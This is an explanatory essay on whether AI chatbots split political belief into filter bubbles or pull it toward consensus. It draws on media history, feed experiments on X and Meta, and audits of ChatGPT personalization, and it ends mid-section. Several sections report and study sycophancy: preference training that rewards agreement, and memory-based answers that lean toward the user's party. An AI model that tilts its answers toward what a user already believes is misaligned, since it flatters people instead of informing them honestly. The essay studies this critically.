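# Does AI split public belief into filter bubbles or pull it toward consensus?

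## What would it mean for AI to fragment or homogenize belief?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now answer political questions for millions of people, and there are two main worries about how this affects public opinion. Chatbots might push people's views apart by telling each person what they already believe, or make their views more alike by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

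Suppose two people in Ohio, a Republican and a Democrat, ask ChatGPT the same question shortly before an election: "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The question comes from the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit in which Princeton researchers sent political questions through real users' accounts. Imagine that the Republican reads mostly about reopened factories and the Democrat mostly about grocery prices. Each comes away with better arguments for what they already thought, and neither knows that the other saw something different. Now imagine instead that both read the same careful answer. They now have more common ground, but if the answer contains a mistake, both now believe it, and so may everyone else who asked.

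The first worry is easy to find in news coverage. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes an hours-long conversation between ChatGPT and Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, about his ballot. Johnson told the chatbot that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. He thinks it flatters him, calling it "just kind of a people pleaser." Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that pushes people further the way they already lean, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." The conversation itself is weaker evidence for this than the quotations are. ChatGPT declined to tell Johnson how to vote, and when one Senate candidate had published little on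 immigration, it did not assume that she held her party's usual positions.

### The terms

A person is in a *filter bubble* when automatic selection shows them mostly what fits their existing views, without their choosing it. Johnson did choose, because he told ChatGPT his politics and asked for help on that basis, much as he might brief a research assistant. If ChatGPT had instead guessed his politics from months of meal plans and job applications, and had adjusted its answers without telling him, he would have been in one.

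An *echo chamber* is a group whose members mostly hear one another and distrust outsiders, whether or not software is involved. Unlike a filter bubble, it requires more than one person. A good article from the other side may be enough to get someone out of a filter bubble, but a member of an echo chamber will read the article and dismiss it because of who wrote it.

Both of those terms describe what people hear, while the next two describe how their views change. Hearing one side doesn't automatically change people's views, since they can read a one-sided answer and not be persuaded. *Polarization* is a widening gap between the views of opposed groups. (Growing dislike between the groups is *affective polarization*, which can rise while views on policy stay the same.) *Homogenization* is a fall in the variety of views across a population.

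*Error correction* is the process by which a society notices that a widely held belief is false and acts on the discovery. Homogenization and polarization are worrying mainly because both can impair this process, which requires somebody to doubt the belief and other people to listen. Homogenization can leave a society with too few doubters, while a polarized society can have plenty who all belong to one camp and are ignored by the other.

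### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. A company trains the model on an enormous body of writing (web pages, books, computer code), adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. All users of that model get the same numbers, and rival companies train on much of the same writing. Both facts push chatbots toward giving everyone similar answers. But the writing contains most sides of most arguments, and a model at this stage can continue a socialist pamphlet about as readily as a libertarian one. It can therefore already give different people different answers, depending on the text that comes before.

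Next the company trains the model on human ratings. Usually, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. This gives the chatbot a recognizable *default answer*, the one it gives when it has no information about who is asking. The default reflects something like an average of the raters' tastes plus the company's guidelines, and on some accounts it also leans toward expert opinion. Strangers who ask the same question get roughly the same answer.

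The same ratings can also make a chatbot's answers differ from one user to another. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement, and the chatbot develops *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or validate the user beyond what the evidence warrants. A sycophantic model gives two people with different views the same answer to a neutral question, but different answers once they reveal those views.

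In the last step, while the user waits, the chatbot starts with the company's standing instructions, which are largely the same for everyone. It may also fetch web pages, and it then adds the user's own words and any information the system has about the user. *Personalization* means changing an answer according to information the system has or infers about the user. Its main source is *memory*, a feature that carries information from past conversations into new ones. The Center for Information Technology Policy explains that ChatGPT's memory draws together earlier conversations even when the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory off, a model can often still access the user's full name, rough location and some usage data. This step does the most to make answers differ between users, and the Princeton audit found that answers leaned slightly toward the user's own party when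 memory was on.

Answers also vary by chance. ChatGPT almost never words an answer the same way twice, even for the same person. An auditor who finds that a Republican and a Democrat got different answers therefore has to check how much two answers to the same person differ.

Outsiders can't tell from a chatbot's design whether it will do more to fragment belief or to homogenize it because, as Batista pointed out to NPR, the companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources. Researchers have to measure the output instead. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. That may well reduce fragmentation, but a chatbot that gave every user the same neutral answer would be very effective at homogenizing belief.

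### How both worries can come true at once

Belief can become more fragmented without becoming less homogenized, as a small invented example shows.

Six hypothetical people hold views on a policy that range from strongly against (negative numbers) to strongly for (positive numbers). Camp A holds views of −6, −2 and 2, and camp B holds −2, 2 and 6. After a period of using AI, camp A holds −4, −3 and −2, and camp B holds 2, 3 and 4.

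The usual measure of variety is the *variance*: take each person's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. With two camps of equal size it splits neatly into two parts:

total variance = variance within the camps + (half the gap between camp averages)²

At the start, the camp averages are −2 and 2, a gap of 4, and total variety is 10.7 + 4 = 14.7. Afterwards, the averages are −3 and 3, a gap of 6, and total variety is 0.7 + 9 = 9.7. Total variety has fallen by a third, which is homogenization, while the gap between the camps has grown by half, which is polarization. A researcher who measured only one of these could correctly report either that AI makes people more alike or that it drives them apart, depending on which one they chose.

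What sort of chatbot would do this? These numbers come out exactly if each person moves three quarters of the way toward the answer they hear, and camp A hears an answer at −3⅓ while camp B hears one at 3⅓. (Three quarters is a convenient fraction, not an estimate of how persuasive chatbots are.) Keeping the three quarters and changing only the answers gives quite different results:

| What people hear | Total variance | Variance within camps | Gap between camp averages |
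|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting views) | 14.7 | 10.7 | 4 |
| One answer for everybody, at 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| One answer per camp, at that camp's average | 4.7 | 0.7 | 4 |
| One answer per camp, further out (−3⅓ and 3⅓) | 9.7 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Each person's own view, repeated back | 14.7 | 10.7 | 4 |

Personalization on its own doesn't widen the gap here. An answer that matches the average of the user's camp makes the camp more uniform but leaves the gap at 4. The gap grows only when the answer is more extreme than that average. An AI that flatters users by repeating their exact views doesn't move anyone. It may make them surer of those views, as Batista fears, but the line can't show this because it records only positions.

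In the original example, the member of camp A who started at 2 moves furthest. This person began on the other side's half of the line, level with camp B's average, and ends up at −2. Camp B loses its own dissenter in the same way. The two camps overlap at the start, but afterwards nobody stands between −2 and 2. The most extreme people meanwhile become more moderate, moving from 6 away from the centre to 4. Each camp therefore loses its dissenters, who are the people best placed to tell their own side that it has got something wrong.

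### How many people ask chatbots about news and politics

Either effect would matter little if few people asked AI for information, and estimates of how many do vary widely. For election information alone, the Center for Information Technology Policy gives a range from 8% of US adults (the Pew Research Center) to 40% (the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center), "depending on how you ask."

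The 8% figure covers only people who said they were using chatbots at the time for information about the 2026 elections. It comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Someone who asked about immigration policy in March, or who read an AI summary above some search results, may not be counted. The local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives the share as 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults. Among those using chatbots this way, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

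The 40% figure is harder to interpret because the Princeton post doesn't give its question wording, sample or date. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots. If the 40% covered only chatbots, roughly four in five chatbot users would have to be asking about elections, compared with 15% in Pew's October survey. The 40% probably covers more kinds of AI, a longer period or a broader definition of election information, but these figures don't show which.

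The wording of a survey question can by itself produce a high estimate of how many people use chatbots for politics. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,000 adults in which 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, which leaves 44% who apparently do. But respondents were choosing a *reason* for using chatbots this way, and "never" was one option in a list with fact-checking and following current issues. Non-users had to reject the question's premise to be counted as non-users. The question was also about politics in general. The figure for intended use is lower. In May, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots, while 68% expected to use news articles to learn about candidates.

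The figures for news show the same problem within a single organization. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about whether they ever use chatbots to get news, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults. In August, it offered a scale from "often" to "never". *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% chose "often" or "sometimes" and another 20% chose "rarely", so 35% get at least some news this way. Growth can't explain the jump from 13% to 35%, because the same scale had already produced 25% in 2025. It seems that some people who would say no to a yes-or-no question will choose "rarely" when it is offered.

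It is therefore safer to track changes within one survey series than to compare levels across several, and the changes are all increases. The share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year, according to Haner. Daily chatbot use rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026 according to AP-NORC (2026), although the Pew Research Center puts it at about a quarter of adults. Use is also concentrated, with 44% of adults using ChatGPT and 24% using Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. ChatGPT's default answer can therefore reach a large part of the country.

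There is a credible argument that these effects are still too small to worry about. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that most people will go on consuming little political news. The figures on news use fit that view reasonably well, since 65% of adults never get news from a chatbot and only 1% prefer to get it that way.

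But those figures leave out AI that people encounter without looking for it. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. The newsletter *voters are using ai to fact check* suggests why surveys may miss some of this use: readers will "just think they Googled something." A search summary usually responds to a few typed words rather than an evening of conversation, so it has less information to use in flattering the reader, unless the search company draws on what it already knows about the account. The most widespread form of political AI may therefore be closer to the one-answer-for-everybody row of the table than Johnson's evening on the porch was.

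## Were earlier fears about television and personalized feeds borne out?

People worried about both outcomes long before chatbots existed. Critics of newspapers, radio and television feared that whole populations would come to think alike, while critics of personalized feeds feared that neighbors would no longer share a common picture of the world. Neither fear came true quite as the critics described. But television probably did narrow American politics for a few decades, and at least one feed has shifted its users' opinions, though not in the way the filter-bubble theory predicts.

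### The fear of the mass audience

The complaint that everyone hears the same things is at least as old as John Stuart Mill's *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being* (1859), the third chapter of *On Liberty*. Mill wrote that people of different ranks, trades and neighborhoods had once in effect lived in different worlds, but "now read the same things, listen to the same things" and go to the same places. He partly blamed newspapers, in which men no wiser than their readers did the public's thinking for it, along with schools, better transport, commerce and, above all, the growing power of public opinion. Once politicians stop resisting what the public wants, he argued, nobody with power has a reason to protect dissenters.

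Mill thought this was dangerous because Europe had kept improving only through its "plurality of paths." He argued that people who meet someone unlike themselves may notice flaws in their own way of living and find a way to combine the best of both. His evidence was thin. His main cautionary example was China, which he described, in the crude manner of his time, as having stood still for thousands of years because its people all followed the same rules.

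Later critics worried about radio, a more centralized technology. In *The Culture Industry* (1944), the German philosophers Adorno and Horkheimer wrote that "culture now impresses the same stamp on everything." They argued that the telephone lets each person speak, while radio makes everyone listen to identical programs, with "no machinery of rejoinder."

Studios and magazines did offer different things to different people, but Adorno and Horkheimer argued that companies sorted consumers by type and income and sold each group a product that differed only on the surface. They thought Chrysler's cars differed from General Motors' in much the same way. If they were right, an audience can be divided into segments and still think alike. A chatbot that matched each user's tone while leading everyone to the same conclusions would fit this description better than radio did.

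Neither Mill nor Adorno and Horkheimer measured anyone's opinions. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills didn't either, but he did turn the fear into something closer to a test. Mills, in *The Power Elite* (2000), a reissue of his 1956 book, in effect asked four questions about how a society forms its opinions:

1. Do nearly as many people express opinions as receive them?
2. Can people answer back immediately and effectively?
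3. Can opinions formed in discussion lead to action, even against the authorities?
4. Do the authorities stay out of the discussion?

The answer to all four is yes in what Mills called a *public* and no in a *mass*. He thought the United States was between the two and had moved a considerable distance toward the mass.

Mills also wrote that few people compare one news source with another, because people tend to choose media that already agree with them. Later writers would treat this as a discovery of the internet age. He doubted that comparing would help much, since the media seemed to offer "variations on a few standardized themes." He therefore believed that Americans sorted themselves into like-minded audiences that heard much the same thing as one another.

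Mills wrongly expected the two parties to grow more alike as politics lost its substance. In an afterword to the 2000 edition, Alan Wolfe points out that the ideological differences between Republicans and Democrats were severe both then and in 1956. Wolfe thinks Mills paid too little attention to moral crusades, including Joseph McCarthy's hunt for communists, which was a major part of politics when Mills was writing.

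### The reply that people listen to each other

From 1940 to about 1960, Paul Lazarsfeld's research group at Columbia University tested whether broadcasts influenced isolated listeners directly, as critics of mass society tended to believe. In panel studies, the researchers interviewed the same people repeatedly while those people decided how to vote, what to buy or which film to see. They found that the media had less direct influence than people assumed. People noticed and remembered what suited them, and they relied heavily on family and friends.

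These studies produced the theory of the *two-step flow*, in which ideas go from radio and print to "opinion leaders," the more attentive people in each social circle, who pass them on with their own interpretation. The best-known account is *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld's study of Decatur, Illinois. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz judged that several attempts to test the theory had largely supported it but also refined it considerably. Mills partly conceded the point, writing that advertisers still regarded these small circles as their great unsolved problem.

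Thirty years later Katz (1987), in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, maintained that the findings still held and that media campaigns rarely cause large changes of opinion. By then Gitlin had fiercely criticized the two-step flow in *Media Sociology*. He agreed that it was probably the most influential single theory in the field, but thought it hid the media's real power. As Katz summarizes the argument, that power lies mainly in keeping things as they are by leaving some options out of the discussion. Researchers who look for changed minds during an election campaign will miss that effect. Katz disputed much of this, but admitted that it would be a "nice puzzle" to test whether opinion would have changed faster without the media. Experiments on social media feeds, which typically last days or weeks, have the same difficulty.

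### Did television make people more alike?

The communication scholar George Gerbner tried to measure television's slow effects by comparing people who watched a lot of it with people who watched little. His group first analyzed samples of network drama, recording features such as how often violence occurred, and then surveyed viewers about the real world. If television makes people more alike, heavy viewers from different social groups should agree with each other more than light viewers from those groups do. Gerbner called this pattern *mainstreaming*.

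In results from around 1980, his group found it in people's expectations of encountering violence. Among light viewers, people with middle and high incomes were considerably less likely than poorer people to think their risk was high. Among heavy viewers, the income groups converged on the more fearful view, with people with middle and high incomes seeing almost as much risk as poorer people did.

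The main problem with this method is that the researchers did not assign people to watch television. A well-off person who watches for many hours a day may be old, ill or out of work, and any of these could explain the fear. The theory is also hard to refute. Gerbner's group found that living in a large city made people more afraid regardless of viewing, and that the link between viewing and fear was strongest among city dwellers. They explained this by a second process called *resonance*. Because the theory has one process for groups that come together and another for groups that react differently, almost any result would fit it. Katz also objected that Gerbner's account assumes viewers are isolated in their homes, which Lazarsfeld's group had disputed.

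Television allowed a cleaner comparison, because some American counties got it years before others. Campante and Hojman (2013), in *Media and Polarization*, used this to show that broadcast television reduced the ideological extremism of US representatives. As their 2010 draft explains in more detail, they compared the change in representatives' positions in counties that got television early with the change in counties that were still waiting. A nationwide event such as the start of the Cold War should affect both groups, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

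Campante and Hojman offer two explanations for why television would make politicians more moderate. Broadcast television had only a handful of similar channels, so it may have drawn citizens' views together, with politicians following (the *ideology effect*). Alternatively, it may have interested people in politics who had not voted before. These people tended to be moderate, so politicians would move toward the center to win their votes, even if nobody had changed their mind (the *motivation effect*).

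Turnout can help to separate the two. In the model, highly motivated citizens always vote. Citizens with low motivation vote only if they see a big enough difference between the candidates, and people in the middle don't. This gives

turnout = 1 − (share with low motivation × share in the middle)

Suppose that 50% of citizens have low motivation and 40% are in the middle. Turnout is then 80%. If television makes politics more interesting and the low-motivation share drops to 40%, turnout rises to 84%. If television instead moves people's views so that 50% are in the middle, turnout falls to 75%. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the further drop in turnout that occurs when the candidates themselves move closer together.)

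Turnout fell when television arrived, which supports the ideology effect. According to the 2010 draft, turnout fell in counties where radio was already common and television therefore did little to widen access to political news, but rose where few people had radio. It therefore seems that both processes operated and that the ideology effect was stronger.

This is good evidence about politicians but much weaker evidence about citizens. Campante and Hojman measured the positions of representatives and inferred from turnout that citizens' views had converged. As they acknowledge, politicians can become less polarized while the public stays just as divided. They also suspect that television amplified changes that began elsewhere in society. In their model, a medium that only brings more people into politics makes candidates more moderate under winner-take-all elections but more extreme under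 proportional representation.

### What the network consensus left out

For decades, television news in the United States came mostly from NBC, ABC and CBS. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, quotes the historian Charles Ponce de Leon, who reports that in the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at the dinner hour showed one of the three network newscasts. By the mid-1970s, the share had fallen to 75%.

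A channel that competes with dozens of others can gain viewers by being different. Matthews argues that when there are only three channels, being different has little advantage, so they end up with similar programs. The networks also used similar sources. According to Ponce de Leon, network reporters relied overwhelmingly on politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for important organizations, which made it look as if everyone who mattered held views along "a relatively narrow continuum."

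CBS correspondent Howard K. Smith went outside that range when he spoke up for the Freedom Riders, activists who rode buses into the South to challenge segregation. He left the network in 1961. By Matthews's account, CBS head William Paley fired him for "editorializing." A few years later, Matthews says, Smith could say the same things without trouble because the mood of the country and of the news organizations had changed. So the consensus could be corrected, but CBS had removed one of the people trying to correct it.

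The networks seem to have done better on Vietnam, at least when Walter Cronkite, the CBS anchor, came out against the war. Matthews thinks his verdict mattered because so much of the country shared the same news, but also cites the critic Louis Menand's point that such moments were rare. Daniel Hallin's history of the coverage, *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), helps explain why. It argues that journalists treat a question as open to debate mainly when officials and other established figures openly disagree about it. Network coverage mostly supported the war while Washington largely agreed on it, and became more critical as that agreement broke down. If Hallin is right, the networks were good at spreading corrections, but usually only after some leaders had accepted them.

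### The filter bubble and its tests

By 2011 the worry was that media would split public belief rather than make it more uniform. In *The Filter Bubble*, the activist Eli Pariser described asking two friends to search Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got news about the spill, and the other got investment information. Pariser predicted that as companies ranked material by what each user was likely to click on, more people would end up in filter bubbles.

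Personalized feeds can polarize a society only if they show people more material they agree with than they would otherwise see, people consume it, and it pushes their views apart.

Evidence on the first step is mixed. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, review several studies of YouTube. In one, real users followed the site's recommendations for more than 20 steps from a starting video. Their politics correlated only modestly with the slant of the recommendations, which leaned slightly right of center for everybody. A study with 100,000 automated accounts found that YouTube led right-wing users to more extreme material. But another found that a user's extremist history soon stopped affecting the recommendations once the user switched to moderate videos, and a fourth found that people who watched extreme channels tended to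 subscribe to them already. That last group seems closer to Mills's audience, which chooses its media, than to Pariser's unwitting users.

The largest early tests of whether feeds change people's views came from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns both, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with feeds that showed posts in chronological order. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Other studies of Meta's platforms found plenty of like-minded content but also no effect on attitudes.

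A team of American social scientists then did the opposite, making recommendations *more* one-sided. They built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos on issues such as gun control and the minimum wage. Participants first answered questions about their views. A week later they watched a starting video, chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos before answering questions again. Some got a balanced mix of recommendations, while others got mostly videos that shared the perspective of the one they had just watched.

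*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The 2023 draft, which covered three of them, found that slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their political attitudes. Liu and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof is now on those who claim that algorithms polarize people. That seems fair for a single sitting, which is what they tested. They can't rule out effects that build up over years, or large effects on a small number of vulnerable people.

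### The experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which a feed did change opinions. X, formerly Twitter, lets people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Without the company's involvement, the researchers recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed, and half of these were assigned to turn the algorithm on. The other 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, and about half of them were assigned to turn it off.

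Here are the average effects in standard deviations, where 0.1 is small for a political attitude. A positive number in the four attitude rows means a shift toward conservative or pro-Kremlin positions.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
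| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the effects in the right-hand column is statistically significant. Turning the algorithm on also had no statistically significant effect on partisanship or affective polarization.

A small standardized effect can correspond to a visible change in answers to a single question. For example, turning the algorithm on raised the share of people with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from 33% to 41%. Turning it off had no effect, and a shortage of participants doesn't explain this, since that group was three times as large.

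Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from whom people follow. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they return to a chronological feed, they will still see those activists' posts. To check this, the researchers looked at what these participants' chronological feeds would have contained after the experiment, and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns off the algorithm after years of using it may keep seeing most of what it led them to.

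Turning off an algorithmic feed can have no effect even if turning it on had one, so Meta's 2020 experiments don't show whether Facebook's algorithm did harm. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry on X may have another explanation. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and they may have differed in other ways that made them react more strongly. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but not for traits such as a desire for control.

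Does the X experiment confirm Pariser's prediction? For the most part, no. In a filter bubble, Democrats should see more liberal material and move left, while Republicans see more conservative material and move right. On X the average user moved in one direction. The algorithm even gave Democrats *more* material from the other side: conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in their chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones. The more one-sided feed was the one made up entirely of accounts they had picked themselves. (Posts by political activists are an exception, since the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly for both groups.)

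But a shift in one direction can still widen the gap between two camps if one moves away while the other stays put. When Gauthier and colleagues split participants by party, the views of Republicans and independents moved while those of Democrats barely did. The sample was too small to test this reliably, so the result is only suggestive. Still, the zero for affective polarization in the table doesn't rule out polarization over policy.

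Another experiment on X did change how people felt about their opponents. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 volunteers install a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension rearranged their feeds to show more or fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. People who saw more of these posts felt colder toward the other side, and people who saw fewer felt warmer. The difference was about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer," which the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told the Centre is roughly three years of natural change, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

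The effect here came from hostility rather than agreement. Quattrociocchi suggests that this reconciles the conflicting results, because changing how many like-minded posts people see often does little, while changing how much contempt they see has a measurable effect. If so, a chatbot that agreed with its user about everything but stayed polite about the other side might do less to make people dislike each other than an angry feed does.

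Each of these experiments changes the feeds of a few thousand people and leaves the rest of society as it was. If feeds have changed how politicians campaign or what newspapers report, that affects everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, so comparing the two groups won't reveal it. Gitlin's objection to Lazarsfeld applies here almost unchanged.

### Are chatbots more like television or like feeds?

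Matthews divides media into two kinds. A *diverging* medium, such as the printing press, gives people access to more varied views and accounts of the facts, so they agree less about what is real. A *converging* medium, such as network television, makes what people hear more alike. He counts social media as diverging and chatbots as converging.

The experiments on feeds give the first of those judgments less support than Matthews assumes. The division also fits print poorly. Matthews credits the press with spreading Protestant ideas and with letting scholars compare texts side by side, which exposed previously unnoticed contradictions. Yet three centuries after the Reformation, Mill blamed newspapers for making everybody think alike. Campante and Hojman handle both cases better by comparing the variety a new medium offers with the variety of what people used before. Printed books offered more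 than hand-copied manuscripts did, while a newspaper that replaces a hundred local conversations may offer less. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's effect should depend on what it replaces. Someone who used to read five websites may now encounter fewer views, while someone who used to hear only one talk-radio host may encounter more.

Matthews argues that chatbots pull beliefs together because the models share training text and, until the user supplies some context, behave "basically the same way for everyone." He quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who says that chatbots "technocratise" information, whereas social media democratized it. His main example is an argument on X about an immigration agent's killing of Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said no, which displeased many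 of the conservatives in the thread, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. The example is striking, but it is a single case about what is visible in a video, and models could easily agree about that and still differ over whether immigration should fall.

Chatbots most resemble network television in their supply, since a few companies serve most users. But only a minority of adults get news from chatbots, whereas nearly every television that was on at dinner time was tuned to the networks. The companies' incentives also differ, because NBC had one broadcast for everyone and had to avoid offending half the country. A chatbot company can please a conservative and a liberal separately, so it has less commercial reason to look for an answer that both will accept.

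Conversations with chatbots are also private. A viewer in 1965 could assume that the neighbors had seen the same newscast, and anyone who spotted a mistake in it could point to the broadcast. A chatbot may make the same mistake in a million conversations without any of the users knowing that others heard it too. People would then share an error, as they could in the network era, but without the common experience that made Cronkite's change of mind matter. Grok's replies on X are an exception, because other people can read and dispute them.

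Chatbots only half satisfy Mills's second test. Users can object, ask for evidence or request the best case for the other side and get a reply in seconds, which seems to address Adorno and Horkheimer's complaint about radio. But Mills wanted people to be able to answer back to opinions expressed in public, where others could hear the objection and be persuaded by it. A user who catches ChatGPT in an error corrects it in only one conversation, and the next person to ask may get the same error. Chatbots do even worse on Mills's first test, since a single model can supply opinions to hundreds of millions of people.

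Finally, a chatbot can adjust its answers to each user, which no broadcaster could do. Matthews thinks this will matter little because only a few heavy users customize their models. The X experiment offers some support, since 76% of participants had been using X's default feed. Sycophancy worries him more. He suspects it is dangerous only for a minority of users who have given the model a great deal of context, but he isn't sure. Memory weakens both reassurances because it can customize a chatbot for someone who has never changed a setting.

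## Do chatbots give different answers to people with different politics?

Chatbots do give different answers to people with different politics, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how researchers test for it. When researchers tell a language model that the user is on the left or the right, the model often changes its position to match. Answers to ordinary election questions asked through a real person's ChatGPT account lean toward that person's party, but so slightly that most readers probably wouldn't notice.

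### How training rewards agreement

Chatbots learn to agree with people largely in the training step where human raters compare answers and a second model learns to predict the raters' choices. Timoneda (2026) reports in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for this step when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that companies probably use many more now.

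Suppose a user mentions that they support gun control and then asks whether it works. The model writes two answers that are equally accurate and equally well written, but one of them comes down on the user's side, and raters prefer that one 55% of the time. (The 55% is invented.) The second model typically turns preferences into scores with a formula like this:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

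If raters have a 55% chance of preferring the agreeable answer, it scores only 0.2 higher. But training pushes the chatbot toward whichever answer scores higher, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

The bonus for agreement matters most when the answers are otherwise equally good. An agreeable but false answer about whether vaccines cause autism should lose far more for inaccuracy than it gains for agreement. Opposite answers about gun control can both be reasonable, so a bonus of 0.2 may be enough to decide between them. If this account is right, chatbots should adapt to their users on contested questions and give everyone similar answers on settled ones, which is roughly what the audits find.

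*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found signs that training on human feedback can make models agree with users more. It also reports that Wei and colleagues found a similar effect from training models to follow instructions, including on political questions.

Companies can train chatbots not to change their answers to suit a user's politics, and they publish rules about politics. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should not have an agenda, and Anthropic scores its models on even-handedness. But Timoneda points out that neither company's published statement covers what a model should do once it has inferred a user's politics.

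### How memory reveals a user's politics

A model can only agree with someone's views if it has some evidence of what they are. People often supply that evidence by stating an opinion or building one into a question. If a chatbot has memory, something a user typed weeks ago can also affect today's answer.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, followed this process in new ChatGPT accounts. They invented a Republican and a Democratic user, each with opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programs, and never mentioned a party. Typing these opinions up to ten times stored nothing in ChatGPT's memory, so the researchers had to discuss them with it. After eight messages about abortion, ChatGPT saved a note that the user "strongly supports abortion rights." It saved nothing after the Republican user defended gun rights in 11 messages.

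After the notes were saved, the researchers opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The model receives the saved notes with each new question and writes an answer that fits both. In its training text, people who oppose gun control also tend to share other concerns, so a note about guns can change an answer about something else.

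This was a small test on an old version of ChatGPT, and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu acknowledge that some of the variation was random. They also entered the same opinions in the settings box where users can describe themselves, and got similar results. The answers for a user with no stated opinions were most like those for the Democratic user whose opinions were in that box. If that holds more widely, personalization changes answers more for Republicans, because Democrats already get close to their personalized answers by default.

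### What happens in real accounts

The Center for Information Technology Policy tested the effect of ChatGPT's memory in people's own accounts. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics in a survey that ChatGPT had no access to. They then installed a browser extension that sent each election question to their account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of the answers on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). The models weren't told which answers ChatGPT had written with memory on.

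Asking everything twice let the researchers separate the effect of memory from chance. Two answers with memory off differ only by chance. An answer with memory on differed from one with memory off by 0.12 SD more than two memory-off answers differed from each other, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

Most of this seems to have come from answers leaning toward the user's politics. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD toward the participant's own party. If both parties' answers moved about equally, the gap between what Democrats and Republicans read grew by roughly 0.2 SD. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, so they think the slant comes from what the answers emphasize. On tariffs, for example, one reader might get an extra sentence about factories and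 another might get one about prices.

The researchers warn that these preliminary numbers may change. The design may also understate personalization, because turning memory off doesn't hide everything about the user from ChatGPT. The researchers wrote all the questions, so no participant argued with ChatGPT or told it during the test which party they support.

### What happens with simulated users

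Most other studies are *persona audits*, in which scripted or simulated users with assigned politics question a chatbot and researchers compare the answers. This method lets researchers control what information the chatbot has about each user, but it is somewhat less realistic.

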